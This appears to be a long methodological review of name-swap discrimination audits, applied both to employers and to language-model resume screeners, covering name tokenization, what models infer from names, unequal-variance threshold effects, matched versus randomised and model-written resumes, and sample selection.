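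Popularity seems to matter in newer models too. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) gave six models sentences with a blank and a choice of two first names to fill it. Across 300,000 responses, the models preferred popular names and older names. A name's age made the most difference, followed by its popularity and then race, so an auditor who pairs an old-fashioned White name with a more recent Black one may be measuring age. These preferences may matter much less when a model has a resume to read, because the models in this study had little other information to use in choosing between the names.

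A model can also link a name to a famous person. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord found in *You are grounded!* that models tended to associate Donald with Trump, and that the text they generated after "Donald is a" differed substantially from the text they generated for other names.

### Which names get their own token

Nayeem and Rafiei checked 497,583 first names, drawn from Florida voter records and state baby-name records, against the tokenizers of 12 models. Some of the models share a tokenizer, which leaves eight distinct patterns. Only 23,095 of the names were single tokens in at least one tokenizer, and 4,052 were single tokens in all of them. The number of single-token names ranged from 4,998 for DeepSeek to 20,020 for Cohere's Aya.

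To compare groups, they used 7,469 names that at least 100 voters shared and that belonged mostly to one race and one sex:

| Names borne mostly by | Number of names | Single token in at least one tokenizer | Single token in all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 1,433 | 64.8% | 14.9% |
| White women | 2,100 | 35.1% | 5.0% |
| Black men | 648 | 25.2% | 2.9% |
| Black women | 879 | 12.1% | 1.4% |
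| Hispanic men | 637 | 37.5% | 3.6% |
| Hispanic women | 1,197 | 16.7% | 2.5% |
| Asian men | 286 | 57.3% | 10.8% |
| Asian women | 289 | 35.6% | 6.9% |

With men's and women's names combined, 47.2% of the White names and 17.6% of the Black names were single tokens in at least one tokenizer, so the odds for a Black name were about 0.24 times those for a White name. Part of the difference arises because the names differ in length and in how many people have them. After adjusting for length, frequency, and sex, Nayeem and Rafiei estimated odds ratios, relative to White names, of 0.42 for Black names (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.50), 0.47 for Hispanic names, and 1.55 for Asian names. Men's names had 3.36 times the odds of women's.

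These adjusted ratios don't mean that tokenizers respond to race or sex as such. Nayeem and Rafiei adjusted for the number of voters with each name, but a tokenizer's vocabulary depends on how often the name appears in text. If people write about men more than about women, men's names will have more tokens in the vocabulary than we would expect from the number of voters with those names, and the same could be true of White names.

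The percentages also use a broad definition, which counts a name as a single token if any of eight versions of it is one. The versions differ in capitalization and in whether a space comes before the name. The GPT-5 tokenizer has single tokens for 13,575 of the names under this definition, but for only 6,769 when the name has an initial capital and a space before it. An auditor therefore needs to check each name exactly as it will appear in the prompt.

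### Token count and hiring judgements

The number of tokens in a name matters to an audit only if models treat single-token names differently from names split into several tokens. To test this, Nayeem and Rafiei built 200 pairs of names. One name in each pair was a single token in three model families (Qwen, Llama and Ministral), and the other was two or three tokens in all three. Both names in a pair belonged to the same racial group and sex, so a difference in race can't explain a difference in how a model treats them. Nayeem and Rafiei also matched the two names as closely as possible on number of voters, length and strength of association with the racial group.

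In the hiring test, the model received a role (screening applicants for a software engineering internship), a name, a short description of the applicant's record, and an unfinished sentence: "In one adjective, [name] seems". Nayeem and Rafiei looked at the probabilities the model gave to nine adjectives, each with a weight w for how favourable it is. "Competent" has a weight of 2.92, for example, and "lacking" has −3.13. The score for a name is

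S = sum over adjectives of (probability of the adjective × w)

and the gap is the score of the single-token name minus that of the split name. A model processes text through a series of layers, and they first measured the score at a middle layer, before the model had settled on its answer. They used half of the pairs to choose the adjectives and layers and the other half to measure the gap.

At the middle layer, single-token names had more favourable hiring scores, with an average gap of +0.072 (95% confidence interval 0.055 to 0.091). Almost all of this came from Qwen, where the gap was 0.200, compared with 0.013 for Llama and 0.004 for Ministral. But the gap reversed to −0.100 (interval −0.150 to −0.060) when the same score was calculated from the model's final output. In a wider test of eight models, the output gap for hiring was negative in seven and close to zero in the eighth.

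A name-swap audit records outputs, so the reversed figure is the more relevant one. If it also held for screening decisions, δ in the formula above would be negative. Because White names are more often single tokens, the error would favour Black names and hide part of any discrimination against them. But completing a sentence with an adjective is a different task from deciding whether to offer an interview, and the effect on those decisions could be negligible or go the other way.

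Nayeem and Rafiei showed that the internal differences could in principle affect a choice. They gave each model two candidates with the same record and altered its internal representation of the two names, pushing one towards "competent" or "promising" and the other away. The model's choice moved as expected for all 200 pairs in Qwen and Llama and for 195 in Ministral. But the researchers chose the strength of these edits, so the results don't show that the natural difference between a whole and a split name is large enough to change a decision.

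The experiment also does not establish that tokenization causes the gaps. Nayeem and Rafiei acknowledge that they could not observe how often each name appeared in the models' training text. If two names are equally common among Florida voters but only one has its own token, that one has probably appeared in more text, and the model may have learned more about people with that name. Token count could reflect this exposure rather than cause the gaps.

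### What models infer from a name

Even when names have the same number of tokens, a model may associate them with different things. For *AgentFairBench*, a benchmark for bias in decisions such as hiring, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) showed each of their 30 full names on its own to four models from three vendors. They asked for the person's race, sex and socioeconomic status, and how familiar the name was. All four models gave the intended race every time, as did ten human volunteers. The names, such as Lakisha Washington and Emily Walsh, were easy to classify by race, and many came from the Boston and Chicago experiment, which the models' training data may have described.

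The models differed sharply on class. One model classified 93% of the Black names as lower status, while Qwen classified none of them that way. Volunteers gave the Black names a lower-status rating 56% of the time. No model or volunteer rated a White name as lower status. Llama also classified 70% of the Hispanic names as belonging to people born abroad. Qwen classified all of them that way, as did volunteers in 95% of their ratings.

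The same list of names can therefore confound race with class in one model and not in another. If an auditor runs the list through several models and finds a racial gap in only some of them, the models may differ in what they infer about class rather than in how they treat race. The volunteers' answers can't establish which models make inferences typical of human readers, because there were only ten volunteers and Morla and colleagues recruited them personally. Morla and colleagues also warn that a model's answer about a name by itself may not match what it infers when the name is on an application.

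Models can recognize race from a name much less often when the name appears in a longer prompt. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) put a first name in a note attached to a user's request for advice, then asked the model whether the user was Black, White or of unknown race. With Black names, GPT-5.2 answered "Black" 8.6% to 35.6% of the time, depending on the list the names came from. Llama 3.1 did so 4.7% to 11.2% of the time, and OLMo 2 hardly ever did.

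Morla and colleagues used full names with no other text, while Tonneau and colleagues used first names alone and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. A resume falls somewhere between the two, since it has a full name but also a great deal of other text. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), which tested five models with 40 pairs of names, acknowledges that a small gap could reflect weak or uneven perception of the names, which the audit did not measure.

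### Associations and decisions

If the strength of a model's associations predicted its decisions, an auditor could work out how much of a contact gap was due to class. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this with Chilean surnames, some of which are strongly associated with the upper class. The study compared ten elite surnames with ten common ones, and with ten rare ones to check whether models were reacting to unfamiliarity rather than status.

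Eight models first divided 100 points among possible social backgrounds for a person with each surname. Seven gave significantly more high-status points to elite surnames than to common ones, and the largest difference was 62.1 points, for Gemini 3.6 Flash. All eight gave more of these points to elite surnames than to rare ones, so rarity doesn't explain the result. The models then scored 192 invented applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid, with the same record under different surnames.

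The associations had almost no effect on these scores. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored applicants with elite surnames 0.01 points lower than those with common ones. Claude Sonnet 5, which had an association gap of 53.6 points, scored them 0.05 points higher. For five of the eight models, the study ruled out an effect larger than a tenth of a standard deviation. The other three results were imprecise or borderline and showed no consistent advantage for elite names.

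Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision effect was 0.20 (p = .63). This is weak evidence by itself, since with eight models the correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be significant. The near-zero decision effects in Gemini and Claude are more persuasive, because they show that a model can have a strong association that doesn't affect its decisions.

The result may not extend to every screener. Most of the prompts listed the evidence about each applicant with explicit scoring weights, so the surname could have little effect. Removing the weights also produced no effect that survived correction for multiple tests, but the study skipped its planned checks of repeated runs and other settings because it had passed its spending limit. The study also tested class in Chile rather than race in the United States.

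In a secondary result, Qwen 3.7 Max gave applicants lower scores when their surnames were included. The penalty was 2.7 points for elite surnames, 3.3 for common ones and 5.8 for rare ones. The interval for rare surnames runs from 2.4 to 9.7 points, so their larger penalty may be due to chance, but an auditor comparing common White names with rare Black ones would want to rule out an effect of rarity.

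### Names compared with other cues

Tonneau and colleagues tested whether different signals of race would give an auditor the same answer, using 14.8 million prompts and three models. They signalled that a user was Black or White in four ways: a first name, an explicit statement, the history of an earlier conversation, or, for Black users only, a request rewritten in African American English. The users asked for advice about whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, or whether something that had happened to them was illegal. None of the prompts involved screening resumes.

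For each prompt, the researchers measured how far each cue changed the model's answer compared with no cue, then correlated these changes across prompts. The changes produced by three lists of names with little overlap correlated at about 0.99. Names and explicit statements correlated at about 0.84. Conversation history correlated with the other cues at about 0.7, and dialect at about 0.49.

Two name lists could produce changes that correlate at 0.99 and still differ on the gap between Black and White users, because that gap is a small part of the total change. Black and White names also produced changes that correlated at about 0.99, so most of what the lists have in common must be the effect of adding any name at all.

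In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues showed gaps between the groups in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. A researcher using a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues on the direction of the gap 32.4% of the time. Names seldom disagreed with the majority and usually showed little or no gap. Dialect disagreed in six of the nine combinations.

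Part of the reason is that cues change more than the signal of race. Rewriting a request in another dialect alters its grammar and vocabulary, and a conversation history adds text on other topics. OLMo 2 never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models. It must have been responding to the wording without identifying the user's race, at least in any way that appeared in its answers when asked.

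It is uncertain how far this applies to hiring, since resumes don't come with conversation histories and few applicants write them in dialect. All three models gave conflicting results on the salary questions, which are the closest to hiring. At a minimum, finding that a screener treats Black and White names alike doesn't show that it would treat Black and White applicants alike if it learned their race in some other way.

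### Controls for names in a model audit

An auditor can match the two groups of names on frequency, length and token count, counting tokens with the tokenizer of the model under test. Matching on single tokens leaves few names to choose from. The percentages in the table above imply that only about 30 Black names are single tokens in all 12 tokenizers, compared with about 320 White ones. Split names are easier to match, because every tokenizer splits more than 1,200 of the Black names and more than 1,800 of the White ones. An auditor could choose names from both groups that split into the same number of tokens. Frequency is harder to match, because it depends on how often a name occurs in the training text. The auditor can count occurrences if the training data is public. Otherwise, the number of people with the name is only a rough guide.

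Whether to match names on tokenization depends on what the audit is meant to measure, as it does with class. An and Rudinger note that even if tokenization were the main cause of unequal treatment, that would not make the treatment fair. Suppose a screener marks down every name that the tokenizer splits into pieces. Black applicants would lose interviews because they more often have such names, but an audit with matched names would find no gap. Such a rule resembles disparate impact more than disparate treatment. An auditor who reports the gap for both matched and typical names can distinguish the two.

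The auditor should also ask each model what it infers from the names, including race, class, age and country of birth. Ideally, the prompt includes the resume and allows "unknown" as an answer, and the questions are put in a separate session so that they don't influence the screening decision. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) uses a model to help choose the names. The researchers ranked candidate names by how much closer their vectors were to phrases such as "Black American community" than to phrases for any other group, and kept the 20 most distinctive for each group and sex. This gives a strong signal, but it may worsen the confounding of race with class, as choosing the names that people recognise most easily does.

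An auditor can use these questions to identify a possible confound, but not to measure how much of the contact gap it explains, since the Chilean study found strong associations but no effect on decisions. To measure the confound's contribution, the auditor still has to vary the applicant's stated background.

Finally, the auditor can use more than one kind of cue. For example, one version of a resume might have a Black name and another might list membership of a Black professional association. The text of the base profile may also be a cue. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of nine open-weight models in which the prose of resumes revealed applicants' demographic identity even after identifying details had been removed. A profile based on a White applicant's resume may therefore still suggest a White applicant when it carries a Black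 name, which would weaken the name's signal. Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting the result for each cue and the range across cues instead of a single pooled figure.

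## Matching qualifications when the decision has a threshold

Even with well-chosen names, an auditor has to make sure the applicants are equally qualified, and James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued in 1993 that even this is not enough. Employers usually contact an applicant only if the application clears some threshold, and the share of a group that clears it depends on how much its members vary as well as on their average. If employers believe one group varies more in ways a resume doesn't show, they may contact the two groups at different rates without rating either lower on average. Heckman concluded in *Detecting Discrimination* (1998) that audits can find discrimination where there is none and miss it where it exists.

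### A false gap from equal averages

Write m for the quality that a resume shows, u for the qualities it doesn't show, such as reliability, and c for the employer's threshold. The employer contacts the applicant if m + u is greater than c. Suppose that u averages zero and follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Then

contact probability = Φ((m − c)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

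An audit gives both groups the same m. Suppose employers also apply the same threshold to everyone and expect the same average u from both groups, so they don't mark down Black applicants. The groups differ only in σ, which is 1 for White applicants and 1.5 for Black applicants, the values Heckman used to illustrate the problem.

| Resume quality relative to the threshold | White names contacted | Black names contacted | Contact gap (points) |
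|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units below | 2.3% | 9.1% | −6.8 |
| 1 unit below | 15.9% | 25.2% | −9.3 |
| At the threshold | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 1 unit above | 84.1% | 74.8% | +9.3 |
| 2 units above | 97.7% | 90.9% | +6.8 |

Very high and very low values of u are both more common in the group whose u varies more. That group gets more calls when resumes are weak, because only applicants with a high u can make up the shortfall, and fewer when resumes are strong, because only applicants with a very low u are rejected. So an auditor who sent weak resumes would report discrimination against White applicants, and one who sent strong resumes to the same employers would report discrimination against Black applicants.

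Unequal variance can also hide real discrimination. In another of Heckman's examples, employers set the threshold a quarter of a unit higher for Black applicants than for White ones. With resumes one unit below the White threshold, they would still contact 20.2% of Black applicants and 15.9% of White applicants. If the threshold for Black applicants were half a unit above the White threshold, the two rates would be equal and the audit would not detect the discrimination.

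Heckman was writing about audits with trained actors, and thought their results, even taken at face value, showed only a slight preference for White applicants. That is a fair description of Chicago, where only the White actor got the job in 9.6% of 197 tests and only the Black actor did in 4.5%. It doesn't fit Washington, where the figures were 19.1% and 5.8% of 241 tests. Sending paper applications removes the differences between actors, but not the problem of unequal variance.

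With paper applications, the source of u is less obvious, since the employer can't see u either. An employer who knew only m and σ would always make the same decision about the same resume. Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, suggests that employers may differ in how much the unseen qualities matter to them, or that they may guess at those qualities, with guesses that vary more for one group. Both explanations are possible, but neither is as natural as the original one, in which the employer meets the applicants.

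### How large the problem could be in the field experiments

In this model, the contact rate shows which side of the threshold an audit's resumes were on, although Neumark considers it hard to tell whether they were of low or high quality because nobody knows who else applied. If employers contact fewer than half of the White-named applicants, m must be below c. The rates were well below half in both the Boston and Chicago study and the experiment by Kline and colleagues, so both belong in the upper half of the table.

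These studies therefore understate discrimination if employers see Black applicants as the more varied group, and overstate it if employers see them as less varied. With no penalty for being Black, a σ only about 14% smaller for Black names would produce the whole 2004 gap, and one 9% smaller would produce the gap that Kline and colleagues found.

Researchers don't know which group employers see as more varied. Some economic models of discrimination assume that Black applicants are harder for employers to judge, which would make their σ larger. Neumark's earlier work found no evidence that employers had better information about White workers, and its imprecise estimates pointed slightly the other way.

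### Neumark's correction

Neumark's solution is to vary the quality of the resumes and see how much each group gains. An improvement in m raises (m − c)/σ by less when σ is large, because a better resume settles less of the employer's uncertainty. If the same improvement is worth the same to employers in both groups, the size of the two gains gives the ratio of the standard deviations:

White gain in (m − c)/σ ÷ Black gain in (m − c)/σ = σ for Black names ÷ σ for White names

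Bertrand and Mullainathan sent resumes of higher and lower quality, so one can try this on their results. When they sorted resumes by statistical prediction, White contact rates rose from 7.18% for the weaker resumes to 13.60% for the better ones. On the scale of (m − c)/σ, that is a gain of 0.36, from −1.46 to −1.10. Black contact rates rose from 5.37% to 8.60%, a gain of 0.24, from −1.61 to −1.37. The White gain is about 1.5 times the Black gain, which would make Black applicants the more varied group. Employers' penalty for Black names would then be about 0.9 units, compared with 0.15 to 0.27 if the variances were equal.

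This version of the calculation is very imprecise. The ratio has a standard error of roughly 0.7, so the true value could easily be 1. Neumark used all the resume features at once in a heteroskedastic probit model and got ratios between 1.15 and 1.37, depending on the sample and the controls. None differed significantly from 1, with p-values from .22 to .56. A ratio of 0.86 would explain the whole gap, but it is 1.1 to 1.7 standard errors below these estimates. The data are therefore only moderate evidence against the claim that unequal variance created the Boston and Chicago gap.

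Neumark also split the effect of a Black name into two parts. The lower value that employers placed on Black applicants reduced contact rates by 5.4 to 8.6 percentage points, and the larger variance raised them by 2.8 to 6.2 points. The simple comparison had found a reduction of about 3 points, so discrimination looks worse after the correction. But each part has a standard error of about 4 points, so the size of the correction is very uncertain.

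The correction assumes that a qualification improves an employer's view of a Black applicant as much as of a White one. If employers don't believe Black applicants' honours and certificates, or don't value them as much, Black applicants will gain less from a better resume, and Neumark's method will wrongly attribute this to a larger variance. The method can partly test the assumption. If only the variance differs, every qualification should lose the same fraction of its effect under a Black name, whereas an employer who distrusts particular credentials would discount some more than others. Neumark's tests did not reject equal fractions, with p-values from .17 to .62, but the estimates for individual qualifications were noisy, so the tests had little chance of detecting a moderate departure. In simulations of one such departure, the method still found no discrimination when there was none.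 When there was discrimination, it got the direction right but the size wrong.

It's also debatable whether the part due to variance should be removed. Neumark gives two reasons for removing it. The legal literature, as far as Neumark knows, doesn't treat assumptions about variance as discriminatory, and the effect arises because auditors send resumes within a narrow range of quality, whereas real applicants vary widely. The second reason seems stronger. If a company's real applicants fall on both sides of the threshold, the effects of unequal variance partly cancel, and an audit with only weak resumes will give a poor estimate of the average gap. As for the legal reason, an employer who passes over a Black applicant because "fewer of them are exceptional" has still used race to make the decision. Neumark notes that employers can't legally act on assumptions about racial averages, and it's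 hard to see why assumptions about the spread should be more acceptable.

### Scoring the same text under both names

An auditor of a language model can submit the same resume under both names, as Gao and colleagues did. Heckman and Siegelman's objection could still apply, because it concerns what the screener adds to the information in the file. It already assumes that the files are equal on average, which random assignment ensures. A model may add something if it infers from a name that the applicant grew up poor or speaks English as a second language.

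A model's scores may also vary more for some names than for others, even if the averages are equal. Suppose a model gives both groups an average score of 60, with a standard deviation of 10 for White names and 15 for Black names. A cut-off of 70 passes 15.9% of White-named resumes and 25.2% of Black-named ones, and a cut-off of 50 passes 84.1% and 74.8%, the same figures as in the table. An auditor who compared only average scores would miss both gaps.

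Neumark's correction was designed for audits of employers, who reveal only whether they called the applicant. An auditor who can see a model's scores doesn't need it to detect unequal variance, because they can calculate the standard deviation of the scores under each set of names and the contact gap at every possible cut-off. If the base profiles resemble the company's real applicants and the audit uses the company's cut-off, real applicants would also experience a gap caused by unequal variance, so the gap is not an artefact of the audit.

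In *JobFair*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested for unequal averages and for unequal variance, which they call spread bias. They took 300 real resumes from healthcare, finance and construction, removed names and signs of gender, and made three copies of each: one marked male, one marked female and one unmarked. They stated the gender directly because a name may also signal social background. Ten models scored every copy from 0 to 10. Seven scored men lower in at least one industry, and none showed spread bias.

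That second result is weak evidence, because Wang and colleagues ran the test on each copy's rank among the three rather than on its score. Suppose the female copies of two resumes score 9 and 3, the male copies score 5 and 7, and the unmarked copies both score 6. The female scores are three times as spread out as the male scores, but the female and male copies each rank first once and last once, so their ranks are equally spread.

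*JobFair* also tests whether a model uses gender to fill in missing information. If it does, the gap between the copies should change as the resume gets longer or shorter. The gap changed in only two of the ten models, Llama 3 8B and Claude 3 Sonnet, both now obsolete. An auditor could run the same test with names, but should compare scores rather than pass rates, because cutting details from a resume also moves it relative to the threshold. The gap in pass rates could therefore change even if the model's penalty for a name stayed the same.

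### Resumes far from the threshold

If a screener answers only "yes" or "no", resumes that are identical except for the name reveal the name's effect only when it is large enough to change the answer. Suppose a Black name lowers a resume's score by 2 points on a 100-point scale, and the cut-off is 80. The answer changes only for resumes that score between 80 and 82 with a White name. If scores are spread evenly between 50 and 90, that is 5% of resumes. If the auditor used only resumes that score above 85, no answer would change, and the auditor would measure a contact gap of zero even though the model marks down every Black applicant.

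For small effects,

contact gap ≈ score penalty × share of base profiles per point of score near the cut-off

An auditor should report the pass rate and be suspicious of a zero gap between groups if nearly every resume passed or nearly every one failed. The auditor can fix this by using base profiles that range from clearly unqualified to clearly qualified, or by recording a finer measure than the final answer, such as a score or the probability the model gave to "yes".

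### Identical copies and randomised templates

Like Kline and colleagues in their study of employers, some auditors of language models fill in a resume template with randomly drawn qualifications instead of using identical copies. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes one such randomised experiment, by An and colleagues.

With a model that reads one resume at a time, this wastes data. If the quality of the resumes shifts scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, and everything else that varies from one reading to the next adds 2 points, then

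variance of the difference between two random resumes = 2 × (10² + 2²) = 208

variance of the difference between two identical resumes = 2 × 2² = 8

The auditor would need 26 times as many pairs of random resumes as matched pairs to estimate the average effect of the name equally well. Randomising does produce many combinations of qualifications and shows how each one affects the screener's decision. The auditor can get this variety and keep the precision of matching by drawing the profiles at random and scoring each one under every name.

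Identical copies work less well when the model sees two candidates in the same prompt, because it can detect the duplication and may treat the task as a test. To avoid this, Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, paired two different resumes from the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and presented each pair twice, swapping the names the second time. If one resume is better by q and a woman's name adds d to a resume's score, the woman's advantage is d + q in one presentation and d − q in the other, so the average is d regardless of q.

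This cancellation is exact for scores, but Rozado asked the 22 models to choose a candidate. If q is much larger than d, the model picks the better resume both times, which gives each name one win whether or not the model is biased. The other candidate now serves as the threshold, and an auditor still has to place the resumes close to it because only nearly equal pairs are informative.

### When a model writes the resume

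Auditors increasingly use language models to write the resumes, because they need thousands and real ones are hard to obtain. If the writing model is given the applicant's name or gender, it may write a different resume, and the auditor will no longer be comparing the same qualifications under two names.

*The Silicon Ceiling* (2024) found large differences between the resumes that GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, wrote for different groups. It gave women less work experience, and gave applicants with Asian and Hispanic names foreign degrees and jobs. An auditor who used these resumes to test a screener would have found score gaps between the groups even if the screener ignored names.

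The differences are subtler in newer models but haven't gone away. *Automating inequality?*, published in PNAS in November 2026, used GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and four other models to write 35,280 resumes for 98 occupations, an average of 60 per model for each occupation. The researchers randomly assigned the applicant's gender in the prompt and kept everything else the same. As Antipov (2026) recounts in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, the women's resumes more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties that rarely lead to promotion.

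Removing the names didn't restore the match. The researchers deleted names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, then trained a classifier to predict from the remaining text whether the model had been writing for a man or a woman. It was right 81% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) points out that this accuracy doesn't measure how easily an employer could tell an applicant's gender from a real resume. The systematic differences still matter to an auditor, because a screener could respond to them without recognising them as signs of gender.

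The study separated the effect of the text from the effect of the label, which any audit with generated resumes needs to do. Write Y(t, g) for the score of a text written for gender t and presented as belonging to gender g. Then

Y(man, man) − Y(woman, woman) = [Y(man, man) − Y(man, woman)] + [Y(man, woman) − Y(woman, woman)]

The first bracket changes only the label on a fixed text, which is what a name-swap audit measures, and the second changes only the text. The study found that models gave the same document different scores depending on the stated gender, and that the wording they had used for men and women also affected the scores. The total effect matters to applicants who have a model write their resumes, but an auditor who attributed all of it to the screener would wrongly include the effect of the writing model's wording.

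In occupations where women hold less than 10% of the jobs, women's scores were about 2.7% lower than men's. Where women hold more than 80%, their scores were higher by a similar amount, so the average gap across all occupations was close to zero. Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI quoted in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), thinks this explains why earlier studies contradicted each other, and recommends auditing each occupation separately.

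The small difference in scores became more noticeable once there was a cut-off. In a simulated first round of screening, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to get through. The effect of a score difference depends on where the cut-off is. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.12 standard deviations produces a gap of 4.8 points when half the applicants pass, but only 2.1 points when a tenth do. The second gap is proportionally larger, however, because men are over 20% more likely than women to pass, compared with about 10% more likely when half the applicants pass.

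Giving the writing models detailed facts about the applicant's education and experience made the texts more alike, but the models still scored men and women differently. Asking for gender neutrality changed little. SMC España reports that an instruction to favour women raised their scores by more than 20%, far more than needed to close the gap.

An auditor can avoid the problem by having the model write each base profile without specifying a name or gender, then attaching different names to the same text. The resumes will match, but they may still be in the wrong place relative to the threshold. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources* reports tests of two recruitment platforms in which generic CVs written by AI scored higher than human-written ones, despite leaving out obvious information. If a screener favours such writing, synthetic resumes may pass a threshold that real applicants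 with the same qualifications would fail, and the employer will learn little from the audit about decisions near that threshold.

### Resumes of known relative quality

To place resumes on both sides of a threshold, an auditor needs to know which ones are better. Field experimenters relied on their own judgement or on employers' past replies. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) instead built resumes whose ranking follows from the job description. They collected 186 job descriptions in 25 categories and had a language model list the required and preferred qualifications in each. The model then wrote a base resume that met exactly the required ones. They made worse candidates by removing one, two or three required qualifications at random, and better ones by adding the same number of preferred qualifications. The better candidate has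 all of the other's qualifications and at least one more, so any sensible screener should prefer that candidate.

The researchers also made equally qualified pairs by rewording a base resume and signaling race and gender through names or items such as an award from a Black professional association. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the resumes so that the results would not depend on one model's style. The researchers checked 80 pairs by hand and removed four with errors.

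Nine models then compared the candidates in each pair and could decline to choose. The table shows how often six of them picked the better candidate. A range means the result differed between resumes written by Claude and those written by Gemini. The last column shows how often the models correctly declined to choose between equally qualified candidates for software jobs.

| Model | Better by one qualification | Better by two | Better by three | No choice between equals |
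|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 94–96% | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 74–77% | 73–81% | 18% |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the larger and newer ones did better. The median model failed to choose in 93% of its errors and chose the worse candidate in 7%, though Llama 3.1 8B chose the worse candidate in 65% of its errors. Accuracy fell by an average of 6 percentage points when the test went beyond software to a broader set of occupations, and by 9 points for real resumes posted on Reddit.

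Results for Llama 3.3 70B show why an auditor needs both measures. The model treated equal candidates equally 96% of the time. But when one candidate had an extra qualification, it usually failed to choose the better one, and 94% of its errors were refusals to choose. A screener that rarely chooses between candidates will pass a test of equal treatment whatever it infers from the names. An audit that finds no contact gap should therefore also show that the screener responds to differences that ought to matter.

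When Castleman and colleagues required models to choose between equally qualified candidates, several models favoured women and Black candidates and chose White men least often. GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. The preferences varied by job, and were weaker or reversed for a sales position that required German. When awards or memberships signalled race and gender and models were allowed to decline, they still picked White men over an equally qualified candidate 14% of the time, and the other groups 24% of the time on average.

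The two copies in these pairs differ in wording as well as in race or gender. The effects of wording should average out in comparisons of how often each group is chosen, provided the wording is unrelated to the group. They don't average out in the rate at which models decline to choose, because a model that favors one phrasing will choose even if it ignores names. To separate the effects of wording from those of demographic signals, an auditor could run the same reworded pairs without those signals and measure how often the model chooses.

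Castleman and colleagues compared candidates in pairs, but their method could also locate the threshold of a screener that reads one resume at a time. The auditor would make a series of versions of each base profile, from three qualifications short to three extra, and submit every version under both names. If the answer changes from "no" to "yes" one qualification later under the Black name, the penalty for that name is one qualification. The average over many profiles would measure the penalty at the threshold, where unequal variance creates no gap. This would work only if the series is long enough to take nearly every profile from rejection to acceptance. The unit would also be rough, because some qualifications, such as a nursing licence, matter much more than others, such as a passion for teamwork.

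## Which applicants, names and jobs an audit represents

Random assignment gives an unbiased estimate of the contact gap for the applications in an audit. The gap in the labour market may be different, because the auditor chose which names, applicants and jobs to include. If the gap differs between the cases the auditor included and those left out, the audit has selection bias.

Suppose the contact gap is 4 percentage points at retailers and 1 point at manufacturers, and that retailers receive 40% of all applications. The average gap in this market is

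0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 points

An auditor who sends 80% of the applications to retailers will instead measure

0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4 points

Sending more applications in the same proportions only makes the estimate of 3.4 more precise.

### Who is missing from the field experiments

Most Black Americans don't have the kind of name that audits use. Gaddis found that only 18.9% of Black children born in New York from 1994 to 2012 had a distinctively Black name, meaning one that Black mothers gave more often than White mothers did. Black mothers gave 15 names more than 3,000 times each in those years, including Anthony, Ashley and Joshua, but only Isaiah was more common among Black mothers than among White mothers. Auditors usually look for names far more distinctive than this definition requires, so the names they use represent an even smaller group.

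The contact gap therefore applies to Black applicants whose names reveal their race. If only names revealed race on a resume, the other 81% would lose no contacts at this stage, and a 2.1-point gap for the remaining 19% would average 0.4 points across all Black applicants. The true average is probably higher, since a college or a club can also reveal race. An employer who can't tell an applicant's race from the resume may still discriminate at the interview, which a correspondence audit doesn't cover.

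An audit also covers only jobs that are open to applications from strangers, which leaves out those filled through referrals, recruiters or internal promotion. Among employers that take online applications, the results depend heavily on which companies the auditor chooses. Kline and colleagues found larger racial gaps in industries whose jobs involve more social interaction, and smaller ones at federal contractors and more profitable companies. Gaps were also much smaller at companies that called applicants from the same few phone numbers, a sign of centralised recruiting. Location mattered less, with only marginal evidence that the racial gap varied between states. An auditor with a limited budget should therefore focus more on covering many kinds of employer than many places.

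Heckman objected that fictitious applicants apply wherever the researcher sends them, whereas real ones may avoid employers who discriminate, so the gap at the average employer may differ from the gap a typical applicant faces. Suppose 20 of 100 employers have a contact gap of 10 points and the other 80 have none. An audit that weights all employers equally will find an average gap of 2 points. But if Black job seekers send only 5% of their applications to those 20 employers, their average application faces a gap of 0.5 points.

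The logic is sound, but it's doubtful how well applicants can tell which companies to avoid. A rejected applicant usually hears nothing and can't compare the result with what a White applicant would have received. Kline and colleagues sent nearly 800 applications per company and could still identify only 23 of the 108 companies as discriminators. Job seekers may learn more from friends who work at a company, but they would need to learn a lot. Applicants who avoid a company also give up the jobs it offers, a loss the contact gap doesn't measure. Kline and colleagues note that if the most biased companies also pay the most, discrimination will contribute more to the disparities between groups.

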